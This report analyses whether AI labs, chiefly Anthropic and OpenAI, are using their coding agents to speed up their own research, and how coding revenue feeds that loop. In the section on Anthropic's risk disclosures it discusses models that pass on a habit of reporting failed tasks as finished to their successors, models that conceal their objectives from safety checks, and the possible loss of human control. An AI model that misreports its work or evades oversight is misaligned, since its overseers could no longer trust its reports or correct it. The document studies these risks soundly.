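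METR saw a similar pattern in a controlled test. Volunteers compete to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible, and 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models an already very fast version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that human work costs about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. The agents found improvements at little cost at first but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low ones first.

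### The estimate and its weak points

Nobody has measured ε(Ȧ,C), so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors that are easier to estimate:

return to research × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

R is total research effort, which combines people, experiments and AI researchers. The return to research is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. The economists assume that both triple every year, which makes the return 1. For C they use Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. A model's score rises about 6.5 points when the computing behind it grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing. For the loop to sustain itself, ε(R,C) must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra index point must raise R by more than about 15%.

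Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model released with Claude Code. The economists assume that AI gave researchers no help in early 2025 and that Anthropic's staff are right about the fourfold gain. On those assumptions, the gain is about 9% per point and the loop's strength is about 0.56, a little over half the threshold at which it would sustain itself. Reaching that threshold over the same 16 points would require a gain of more than ninefold.

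Several of the inputs probably make the loop look stronger than it is. Anthropic says the staff overestimated their gain, and they were describing Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points refer to different models. Most importantly, making researchers four times as fast doesn't speed up research fourfold, because experiments still need chips. Suppose research effort depends one third on labour and two thirds on computing, roughly the division that one older estimate gives for the cost of training. Four times the labour then multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is only 3% per index point.

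Other inputs weaken the case that the loop falls short. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and recent models have probably helped much more than early ones. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, each of the last four raised it by 19%, which is above the threshold. The tripling of A each year comes from a 2024 study of one stage of training, and a newer estimate for the whole process is tenfold a year. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, the return to research is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop already sustains itself. But if research effort has also grown tenfold a year, which is possible now that labs run so many agents, the return drops back to 1.

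The estimate can't settle whether the loop can sustain itself, because changing one input moves the result across the threshold. Two of the researchers who made it, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate does show which measurements are missing. The most useful would be how much a lab's research speeds up when its staff switch to the next model, which labs could publish without revealing much. Instead, they have mostly published the value of tokens and the amount of code.

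### The software loop and the money loop

The calculation so far leaves out customers. It covers the software loop, in which AI improves algorithms while computing power stays constant. A lab could run that loop with investors' money and no sales at all. Revenue adds a second loop, in which better models bring in more income (Y), the income buys computing, and the computing makes better models. Cunningham and colleagues give the condition for both together:

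ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))
\+ ε(Y,C) × (ε(C,T) + ε(C,D))
\+ ε(C,A) × ε(Y,C) × (ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ,A)) > 1

The top line is the software loop. In the middle line, income pays for more training compute (T) and data (D). In the bottom line, it pays for compute to run experiments (E) and AI researchers (K).

Suppose the software loop has the estimated strength of 0.56 and each index point raises a lab's revenue by 5%, an invented figure. Ignoring data, the middle line is 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.33. If computing makes up two thirds of research effort, the bottom line is two thirds of that, or about 0.22. Adding these to the software loop's 0.56 gives about 1.1. In this example, neither the software loop nor the money loop can sustain an acceleration on its own, but together they can, as long as each index point raises revenue by more than about 4%.

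Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 31-fold between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, roughly the period in which its models gained those 16 points. Better models don't explain all of that growth, since Claude Code was new and customers needed time to adopt it. If they did, each point would have raised revenue by about 24%. Even if they explained only a fifth of the growth, the effect would pass the threshold in this example.

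The economists' figures suggest that money for computing has mattered at least as much as better algorithms. Algorithms that improve threefold a year add about 7 index points a year. The computing used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which adds 9 or 10 points. If it had stayed constant, models would have improved less than half as fast.

The two loops are also hard to separate in practice. Brown told investors that Anthropic multiplies its physical computing by the savings it discovers, so a fourfold saving lets 100 units of computing do the work of 400. But some savings work only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues model the extreme case as C = min(A,T) × T, where C is capability, A is software and T is computing. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing until the lab buys more chips.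 In that case, a lab that lost its coding income would also stop benefiting from software improvements.

The money loop is probably weaker and slower than the example suggests. Anthropic orders computing more than a year ahead, while a better algorithm can go into the next experiment within days. A single lab can outbid others for chips, but the labs together can't buy more than the factories make, and Anthropic already pays higher prices for capacity at short notice. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The loop also depends on the 5% continuing, and Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. Cunningham and colleagues left this loop out of their estimate partly because they expect it to be slower.

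### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic asks a simpler question about its own work: whether AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration of AI development. In September 2026, it concluded that this hadn't happened. To answer the question, Anthropic must exclude any speedup that more staff and chips would have produced anyway. Suppose a lab now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in eighteen, and its extra staff and chips would have doubled the pace on their own. AI then accounts for a factor of only 1.5, which falls short of the twofold criterion. For Anthropic, this correction is large and uncertain because its staff and research computing have each grown about fivefold in a short time.

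The finding is consistent with the calculation on labour and computing. If labour counts for a third of research effort, researchers would have to produce eight times as much before AI doubled the pace, and the median estimate among Anthropic's research staff was only four times. The finding is also the best evidence that the internal-use figures overstate progress. In the same month that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code, and its internal use was worth 250 times as much as in January, the company judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic made this judgment itself, using data that outsiders can't check.

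The test doesn't measure whether the loop sustains itself. A lab could reach a twofold acceleration by using up the easy improvements and then slow down again. Another lab could be well below twofold while each new model helped more than the last, which would be the start of a self-sustaining loop. The September finding is therefore consistent with the loop sustaining itself or not. It may also soon be out of date, because the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months before the finding.

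## How do the companies describe the link?

Outsiders learn how fast a lab's research is moving mostly from the lab itself, and labs tailor what they say to their audience. Investors want to hear that a lead will last, lawmakers ask about dangers, and programmers want to know whether the tool works. Anthropic has talked to all three groups about Claude helping to build Claude, while the other labs have said less about using their own models this way.

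### What Anthropic told customers and the public

In February 2025, Anthropic used the link as a selling point, offering Claude Code's first customers the tools it used to improve Claude. About five weeks later, NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that the company would add security protections if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up AI development too much.

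Anthropic published the fullest public account, *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on 4 June 2026. Its timeline of work at the company runs from people typing code by hand to a future stage called "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?". At that stage, agents would build and train models themselves, and Claude would keep improving Claude. Favaro and Clark think this could greatly benefit science and medicine, but could also make people more likely to lose control of AI systems.

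They are least certain about whether such systems would do what their makers intend. Self-improving models might solve AI safety problems that people haven't solved, or have the judgment to stop the process if they couldn't. But flaws could also build up from one model to the next, and people might lack the tools to notice them.

Favaro and Clark refer to Claude Code throughout the essay, because the share of code written by Claude began to climb when the tool was released. They never mention that customers pay for it, or that the tool that speeds up Anthropic's research is also one of its main products. They say a lab might keep going when it would be safer to stop because of competition between companies and between countries. A company that continued while others paused, they write, "could inherit the lead". An essay on technical trends doesn't have to cover sales, but revenue would have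 belonged on that list, since a lab that stops releasing models also risks losing customers.

Clark explained the essay's purpose in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, saying the best approach was "to socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming. He expected AI progress to speed up in the coming years, contrary to some popular opinion, and wanted lawmakers to hear about recursive self-improvement before it became a common subject. The message to governments was mainly about preparation, because societies would need ways to verify that AI systems' work was correct and matched what people intended.

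### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic presents the same process as a commercial advantage in its amended prospectus of 2 November 2026. It wrote that "each version of Claude is used to help build the next", according to Business Standard. The company said that each gain from using Claude internally builds on the last, "continuously accelerating our pace of development", and that this strengthens its lead over rivals. Anthropic uses Claude to write code, run experiments, prepare training data, and automate evaluations and safety audits.

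The claim about leadership is weaker than the claim about speed. Anthropic's rivals also use coding agents in their research, and if they gain as much as Anthropic does, everyone moves faster without anyone's lead growing. To increase its lead, Anthropic would need to have a better agent than its rivals or use its agent more effectively, and its stretches of weak sales in 2026 suggest that it can't count on having the best one.

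Anthropic also told investors that Claude lets it grow without hiring in proportion. Its headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while quarterly revenue rose 86-fold, so revenue per employee rose up to 17-fold. The company sensibly attributes only part of this to Claude. A business that sells access to a model can serve many more customers with the same staff if it has enough chips, so most of the increase could have happened even if no employee had used Claude.

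The draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September connects the research to the sales more directly. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic explained that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. The later passage on internal use adds that Claude helps Anthropic produce new models sooner. Together, these statements imply that using Claude for research helps Anthropic increase revenue and avoid losing customers, though the reported passages don't make that connection explicit.

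### The same process as a risk

Anthropic also had to describe its risks, including those of automating research and safety audits. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a passage from the October filing about models that write much of the company's code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Anthropic warned that such a model, if misaligned, could undermine that work, introduce weaknesses into future models, or operate outside the company's control.

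Suppose Claude writes the safety tests for the next Claude, and it tends to report a task as finished when a small part has failed. Its tests may not check for this, so the next model could inherit the habit, pass the tests, and write the tests for its own successor. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that flaws copied in this way could be "difficult to detect or remediate". People can catch them by writing some of the tests themselves, but this slows the process that Anthropic advertises as an advantage.

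Anthropic also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. For example, if a thorough evaluation takes six weeks and faster research shortens the time between models from sixteen weeks to five, evaluators would still be testing one model when the next arrives. They would then have to hire more people, test less, or hand more of the testing to Claude.

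Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure how well models are aligned "may decline as a result". A decline would make it harder for the company to judge whether the loop was still safe, and outsiders rely heavily on that judgment.

Anthropic wrote that it believed its investments in safety techniques would let it manage the risks and gain "substantially more leverage from Claude" in developing models. It is hard to tell how large those investments are because the draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. The prospectus also called the returns unclear and acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for chips, money and skilled people. In a separate post, Anthropic said that safety work took 6% of its AI research computing in a sample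 week in July, and 12% of the computing used for research driven by AI. One week is too little evidence to judge a policy, but the difference suggests that a larger share of Claude's research went to safety than of the company's other research.

In a warning about its culture, Anthropic came closest to admitting that commercial pressure could change its behaviour. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article on the October filing, reports the company's warning that it could drift from its mission because of competitive pressure, rapid growth or the departure of senior staff. Anthropic describes this as a risk to its business because it believes its culture contributes to its success.

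### The November threshold disclosure

In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic also warned more specifically that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy. That definition is a twofold acceleration, which the company judged in September had not yet happened.

The new warning concerned future models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, states that Anthropic had not judged any existing model to have crossed the threshold and was still evaluating the data.

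That headline is misleading in one respect. A lab can meet Anthropic's definition with people directing all the research, as long as AI makes them fast enough, whereas recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense requires a system that can build its successor without them. Anthropic said separately that it didn't expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models by itself, without substantial human oversight or people understanding the process, even if this became technically possible. It was also considering changes to its policy to keep people in control. KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie* reports that the company thinks AI could automate research on a large scale as early as 2027.

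Anthropic also admitted that it had missed earlier accelerations, but reports of the passage differ. UA.News writes that the company didn't always identify them immediately. The Romanian article *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* has Anthropic saying, in what it presents as a quotation, that it didn't identify significant accelerations in its pace of development before they occurred, and might not in future. Inc. Russia goes furthest, reporting that specialists recognised jumps in the models' abilities only after they had finished building the models. The Romanian version is probably closest to the original. Failing to forecast a change is less serious than failing to notice it, but even the mildest version weakens the assurance about existing models.

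Some delay is unavoidable. If Claude's help doubled the pace of research in January, a single month's results would be too noisy to show it. Anthropic would need perhaps three or four months of data to be confident, and by then it would have built another model or two at the faster pace. It could therefore report truthfully that it had judged no model to be over the threshold after one had crossed it. Projections such as the November warning can give earlier notice, but the company has a poor record with them.

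### Is "closing the loop" the business plan?

After reading the October filing, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement. He added that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Press reports describe a much more ordinary strategy. According to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), Anthropic plans to sell to more businesses, improve its models through customer feedback, and reinvest revenue in research, staff and computing. It wants Claude to carry out long professional tasks independently in finance, healthcare, manufacturing and other industries, and it estimates that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic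 IPO prospectus* likewise reports that the company earns its money by charging customers for use. Anthropic therefore has a plan besides improving itself, since it expects most of its income to come from selling work to other businesses.

But the ordinary strategy and the loop are compatible. Revenue pays for research, Claude speeds it up, and the new models bring in more revenue. Anthropic's remarks on its release cadence and leadership position support at least a weaker form of Mowshowitz's point about rivals, which is that a company will lose customers to competitors whose research moves faster.

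The answer also depends on what "closing the loop" means. In Anthropic's June essay, it means the stage at which agents build and train models themselves. In November Anthropic told investors that it didn't expect to be able to do this safely without substantial human oversight, so a plan to close the loop in that sense would contradict its filing. Mowshowitz wrote before the amendment came out, since he was still waiting for the third-quarter results it contained. If he meant a loop that keeps getting faster with people still in it, he is close to right. Anthropic presents that loop as a source of its lead, though not, in the reported passages, as its whole plan.

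### Why the companies put coding first

Amodei has given different reasons for Anthropic's commercial success at different times. In the 2025 interview with Big Technology, he said that most of Anthropic's revenue came through the API, from companies that build Claude into their own products. Anthropic was betting more on the model than on applications, so it had an interest in making the model better at whatever those companies used it for.

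In December 2025 he gave Fortune an explanation based on safety. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his argument that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs the same qualities to avoid disaster. Businesses do restrict their agents heavily, but coding customers have also paid for agents that ask for permission less often, so customers don't always prefer the more cautious product.

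He gave the research reason in January 2026, on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said he had imagined that rapid progress would happen when labs made models that were good at coding and AI research, then used them to produce the next generation faster. On this account, coding ability is a step towards automated AI research and would be worth having even if nobody bought it. He was describing his past thinking in hindsight, and Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for focusing on coding. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits the early focus on coding with drawing a steady stream of business customers.

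### OpenAI

OpenAI has used the link to sell Codex more openly than Anthropic has used it to sell Claude Code. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the model its first to be "instrumental in creating itself". The Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. These tasks make up much of the daily work of building a model, but they don't include deciding what to build, so the phrase suggests more independence than the examples support.

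Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a post that, according to a brief summary in Axios, described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. This concern about openness between researchers differs from Anthropic's worry that models will outrun the tests. Calling one agent a useful helper in training doesn't contradict OpenAI's warning, since a much more capable agent can still be a threat.

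OpenAI presented its automated research intern as an achievement in its September 2026 post on research acceleration. The post gives detailed evidence that a product sold to programmers also does research work. But when OpenAI's executives talk about revenue, they discuss Codex as a product. Brockman and Friar credited coding agents and business customers for the strong third quarter, and neither mentioned automated research in the reported interviews.

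Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has been more worried in public. Insurance Journal reported in 2026 that he urged "extreme caution" with the pace of AI, and he signed the paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues on an intelligence explosion. His signature shows that he is concerned about the loop, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, and a customer reading about Codex would be unlikely to come across it.

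### Google, Meta and xAI

Google has mostly described AI-written code as a matter of efficiency. Sundar Pichai reports the share of new code that AI generates and has estimated how much it speeds up the company's engineers. Google was also early to report an AI system speeding up the training of its own models, with AlphaEvolve in 2025, but it presented this as a saving in computing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, said on the same Davos panel as Amodei that it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could close without a person in it.

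On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta was building a coding agent and an AI research agent to advance its own Llama models, and wasn't trying to make a general tool for developers. In a public letter that July, he wrote of "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", a process he called slow but undeniable. He connected the agents to AI research but not to sales. Meta wanted them even though it had little coding revenue to protect.

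Comparable statements from xAI are hard to find. Its owner, SpaceX, went public in June 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus (14%) covered risks. Anthropic's draft gave them about 80 of 261 pages (31%). SpaceX also has rockets and satellites to describe, and a page count can't show what the company thinks about automated research. Its purchase of Cursor puts a coding business and an AI lab under one owner, so investors would have good reason to ask how the two will work together.

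### Advantage, danger or silence

The statements are easier to compare by date and audience.

| Date | Company and audience | What it told them | How it presented the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic, customers | Claude Code is a tool it uses to improve Claude | Advantage |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, the public | A model that can replace a junior researcher needs more security | Danger |
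| April and July 2025 | Meta, the public | Its agents are for its own research, and its systems have begun to improve themselves | Advantage |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, the public | Self-improvement is potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information | Danger |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, the press | Sales follow from safe, controllable models | Not mentioned |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, Davos audience | Models good at coding and AI research will speed up the next generation | Advantage |
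| February 2026 | OpenAI, customers | A Codex model helped to create itself | Advantage |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, public and lawmakers | Claude speeds up AI development, and people could lose control | Both, mostly danger |
| October and November 2026 | OpenAI, the press | Coding agents and business customers brought growth | Not mentioned |
| October and November 2026 | Anthropic, investors | Claude strengthens its lead, and may outrun its safeguards | Both |

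Descriptions of the loop as an advantage tend to come from people with something to sell, while warnings about it tend to come from safety policies, research posts and legal disclosures. Anthropic's amended prospectus is unusual because it describes the loop to shareholders as both an advantage and a risk.

In most of these statements, the companies say that their coding agents help with their research. They mention money much less often. Anthropic told investors that it reinvests revenue in research, and in its draft prospectus it tied revenue to frequent releases. No company says in these statements that coding revenue makes it automate AI research sooner than it would otherwise choose to. Anthropic's warning about drifting from its mission could cover this kind of pressure, but it doesn't mention coding or automated research.

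Companies rarely admit that revenue affects their judgment, so their silence about it is weak evidence that it doesn't. The silence also doesn't show that revenue is the hidden motive. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the research aim directly and explained it without referring to sales.

### Do the warnings help to sell shares?

Sceptics suspect that the warnings are advertising. A company that says its product may soon improve itself implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and people who believe this may want to own shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and the essay came out three days later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, pointed out that the warning came just as the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. Tom's Hardware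 wondered whether the warning was bluster, coming only weeks after Anthropic had called its Mythos model too powerful for public release.

The timing is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it seems. Favaro and Clark used data and staff comments from May, so they were presumably working on the essay before the submission, although the company was also preparing its share sale by then. The warnings are also older than the sale. Anthropic had a security threshold for automated researchers in March 2025, and OpenAI warned about an intelligence explosion in its 2023 safety framework. A company can still find it convenient to repeat a long-held concern before a share sale, and the most prominent warning did come at the most profitable time.

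Some of Anthropic's disclosures are poor advertising. It told investors that it had missed earlier accelerations, that its ability to measure alignment may decline, and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Inc. Russia thinks the frightening statements may be partly marketing, but notes that Claude's abilities in coding, mathematics and cybersecurity really did improve sharply in 2026. This view is sensible because a warning can be true and also useful to the company.

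Anthropic's defenders can also point to securities law. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstates an important fact or omits one that readers need to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic could therefore owe damages if it invented its account of self-improving AI.

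This reply works much better for some statements than for others, because the law mostly punishes companies for making a business look safer or more promising than it is. Suppose somebody buys a share for $100, and it falls to $60 after a flaw that Claude passed on to its successor forces Anthropic to withdraw a model. The buyer could seek up to $40 if the company had hidden the danger, but the claim would be much harder to win if the company had clearly warned of it. If no such flaw appears, the unneeded warning won't have caused buyers any loss. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to list a danger and little reason to play it down. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

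The claim that the loop strengthens Anthropic's lead is more open to legal challenge, since a buyer could lose money by believing it. But even here Anthropic wrote "we believe", which makes the statement an opinion, so a buyer would normally have to show that the company didn't hold that opinion or hid facts that undercut it.

The statement that no existing model had crossed the threshold has the strongest legal backing. Courts have found it misleading to describe a risk as merely possible when it has already come true. If Anthropic had concluded by 2 November that AI had doubled its pace, writing that it "may" soon meet the definition would have been a serious legal mistake. This protection is limited because the company makes the judgment itself and can honestly make it late. The June essay and the interviews weren't part of the registration statement, so this strict liability doesn't cover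 them.

Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks Anthropic used the prospectus to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He has a point about emphasis. The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is blunter than anything in the June essay, but Mowshowitz notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly. Anthropic also told investors that it expected to manage the risks and get more out of Claude. If the warnings were mainly meant to sell shares, one would expect Anthropic to dwell on the most dramatic one in the prospectus. It may have kept that warning short because its lawyers preferred dry language, or because it expected shareholders to find it alarming rather than exciting. David Hsu of the Wharton School, commenting on the filing for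 CBS News, did find it alarming. In his view, Anthropic wants investors to fund a race towards more independent AI systems even though it concedes that their abilities "could outpace safety".

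## Would the companies automate AI research without coding revenue?

Nobody can directly observe what the labs would do without coding revenue. The best available evidence comes from comparing Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, with companies that set out to automate AI research when they earned little from coding, and with others that have hardly earned anything from it.

Coding revenue is a cause of a company's effort to automate its research if, without the income, the company wouldn't have tried or would have treated the work as a minor project. It is an accelerator if the company would have tried anyway, but later or on a smaller scale. It is a by-product if the company built coding agents for its own researchers and then found that other people would pay for them. These roles can overlap. For example, a lab might sell a tool it built for itself and spend the proceeds on more chips.

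### OpenAI's target dates

OpenAI announced its plans for automated research before coding brought it much money. On a livestream in October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki said they wanted a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026, and a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run its own projects by March 2028 (The Decoder, *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*). Altman called the first date "plausible" (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). He also warned that OpenAI might miss the goals completely (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*).

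OpenAI's run rate had reached $13 billion that August, and the company expected ChatGPT's growth to take it past $20 billion by the end of the year, Inc. Russia reported, citing Reuters. Codex brought in only about 5% of OpenAI's income in January 2026, so its share was probably no larger when the company chose its dates.

Altman may have been counting on future coding income. He said OpenAI would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and he expected the money to come from subscriptions, hardware and products for businesses. He said OpenAI had no plans to rely on advertising. OpenAI has since changed its plan and begun to sell advertising, but in September 2026 it was still aiming for March 2028.

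Attracting investors is a more likely commercial motive. OpenAI announced the dates as it finished converting to a public benefit corporation, which gave it new ways to raise capital (ARY News, *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*). It had also committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure. A date for an automated researcher helps explain to investors why a company would need so much computing power.

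OpenAI's descriptions of the second goal have become more modest since then. In March 2026, Pachocki described "a whole research lab in a data center", according to a summary of Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, which calls the goal the company's "North Star". By June, he and Altman were predicting only that AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem" with people by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* leaves open whether the change had technical or social reasons. In September, OpenAI described the planned researcher as working under human supervision. In November, it asked readers not to take its progress reports as "an intention to pursue full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement.

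OpenAI's coding revenue grew rapidly during the same months. If that revenue had been driving the ambition to automate AI research, one would expect the company to promise more as the revenue grew, but it promised less. This is weak evidence, because a company can promise less without working more slowly, and building an automated AI researcher was still one of the three core goals in the June post.

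### Fear of being overtaken

Altman and Pachocki also wrote in June that within a few years, AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress. A lab that believes this has a strong reason to automate its research before its rivals automate theirs, even if it has no customers.

Google seems to have reacted this way. In April 2026 it assembled a team to close the gap with Anthropic in coding, according to Mint's *Google taps Sergey Brin to lead a specialized AI strike team*, which relays a report by The Information. Google eventually wants models that can code their own upgrades. In a memo to staff, co-founder Sergey Brin called for Google to "turn our models into primary developers" to win "the final sprint".

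Google's work on AlphaEvolve came before the strike team, and advertising presumably paid for most of it. Google's own coding income can't explain AlphaEvolve and probably can't explain the strike team, but Anthropic's coding success may well explain the team. Coding revenue at one lab can therefore push another lab towards automated research, even if that lab earns almost nothing from coding.

The same thing may have happened at OpenAI. Mint reports that early in 2026 the company decided to concentrate on beating Anthropic in coding tools, and shut down its video service, Sora. OpenAI wanted the same agents to win customers and to speed up research, so it's hard to say how much each motive contributed.

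### Would labs build coding agents for themselves?

A lab might also start with code because code is easy to score and so convenient to train. The Tokyo company Sakana AI did so without a coding product to sell. Its Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The system keeps a growing collection of versions, has them produce modified versions of themselves, and tests how well the new versions fix real software bugs. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the agent's score on SWE-bench more than doubled, rising by 30 percentage points.

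However, agents aren't always best at coding in real research work. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents completed 79% of jobs monitoring training runs without help, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. They succeeded at 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Code that serves millions of users has to work with a lot of existing software, so passing tests may not be enough. The ease of scoring code therefore explains why labs began with it better than it explains what their agents now do well.

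Labs also have good reason to build coding agents for their own staff. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024.

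These questions were hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents. But even if they exaggerated by half, a lab with no customers would still want such a tool, so it is plausible that coding revenue is partly a by-product of building it.

### Companies with little or no coding income

Sakana AI opened a laboratory devoted to recursive self-improvement in June 2026. It had worked on the idea since 2024, when it used a language model to invent a better way of training language models. It says it opened the laboratory because Japan has less computing power than the American and Chinese leaders in AI, and because it wants Japan to have advanced AI of its own. It lists an assistant for strategy research as its first commercial product.

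Sakana hopes that self-improving systems can make up for a shortage of chips by finding good solutions in few attempts. Its program ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 attempts on a problem where other methods need far more. The Decoder notes that nobody has shown that such efficiency can offset the advantage of large data centres. Sakana's aims didn't depend on coding revenue.

Investors have been willing to pay for the same aim at several American start-ups:

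- Recursive Superintelligence raised its $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, before publishing any concrete technical results. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that it plans to automate AI research first and then the rest of science.
- Mirendil raised $200 million in June 2026, at a valuation of $1 billion. Dina (2026), in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*, describes a plan to sell automated AI research to everyone. In November the company raised another $1 billion.
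- Discovery Loop, a company that the former Google engineer Jeff Dean founded with three others in August 2026, raised $1.2 billion by December. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, says it wants to build AI that solves important problems in machine learning, science and engineering.

Google or its parent Alphabet invested in all of them, in Recursive's case through its venture fund GV. Google is therefore funding automated AI research both inside and outside the company, mostly with money that doesn't come from coding.

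These start-ups are partly tied to coding revenue. Investors backed them after Claude Code had shown how much customers would pay for agents, and Mirendil intends to sell research tools that are closely related to coding agents. Without the coding boom, the start-ups might have raised much less. Sakana's work from 2024 and the dates OpenAI gave in 2025 are stronger evidence, because both came before most of the boom.

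### What coding income adds

The start-ups also show that automating AI research attracts relatively little money on its own. Recursive, Mirendil and Discovery Loop have announced about $3.05 billion in funding between them. Even on the lowest estimate, coding income paid for about two thirds of that amount in research computing at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 alone.

Dean says Discovery Loop already runs experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations". EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, but not how large they were or what they found. With 43 employees, the company has plenty of money per person, but it would struggle to pay for training several frontier models.

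There is some evidence that Anthropic's greater resources have made it faster. METR, which had unusual access to the company's internal data, reported in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR thought AI's own contribution probably caused most of the acceleration.

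Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, relays complaints from sceptics who dispute this. They object that Anthropic removed much of the data from the public report, and that its spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Coding helped under either explanation of the acceleration, through the agents' own contribution if AI was responsible, or through income that helped to pay for the computing, along with investors' money, if computing was.

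Coding revenue also gives a lab a reason to release each advance quickly, because customers soon move to newer models. Recursive raised $650 million without showing a result, and a company in that position can take its time. A lab with coding customers has to turn its research into a product every few months, and each new product is also a better tool for its researchers.

### What the autumn slowdown can test

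If coding revenue stalled, the competing explanations would predict different things.

| Explanation | Prediction if coding income stalls | Evidence from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding revenue is the motive | Labs eventually cut back on automating research, or turn to whatever sells better | OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, up 62% from September |
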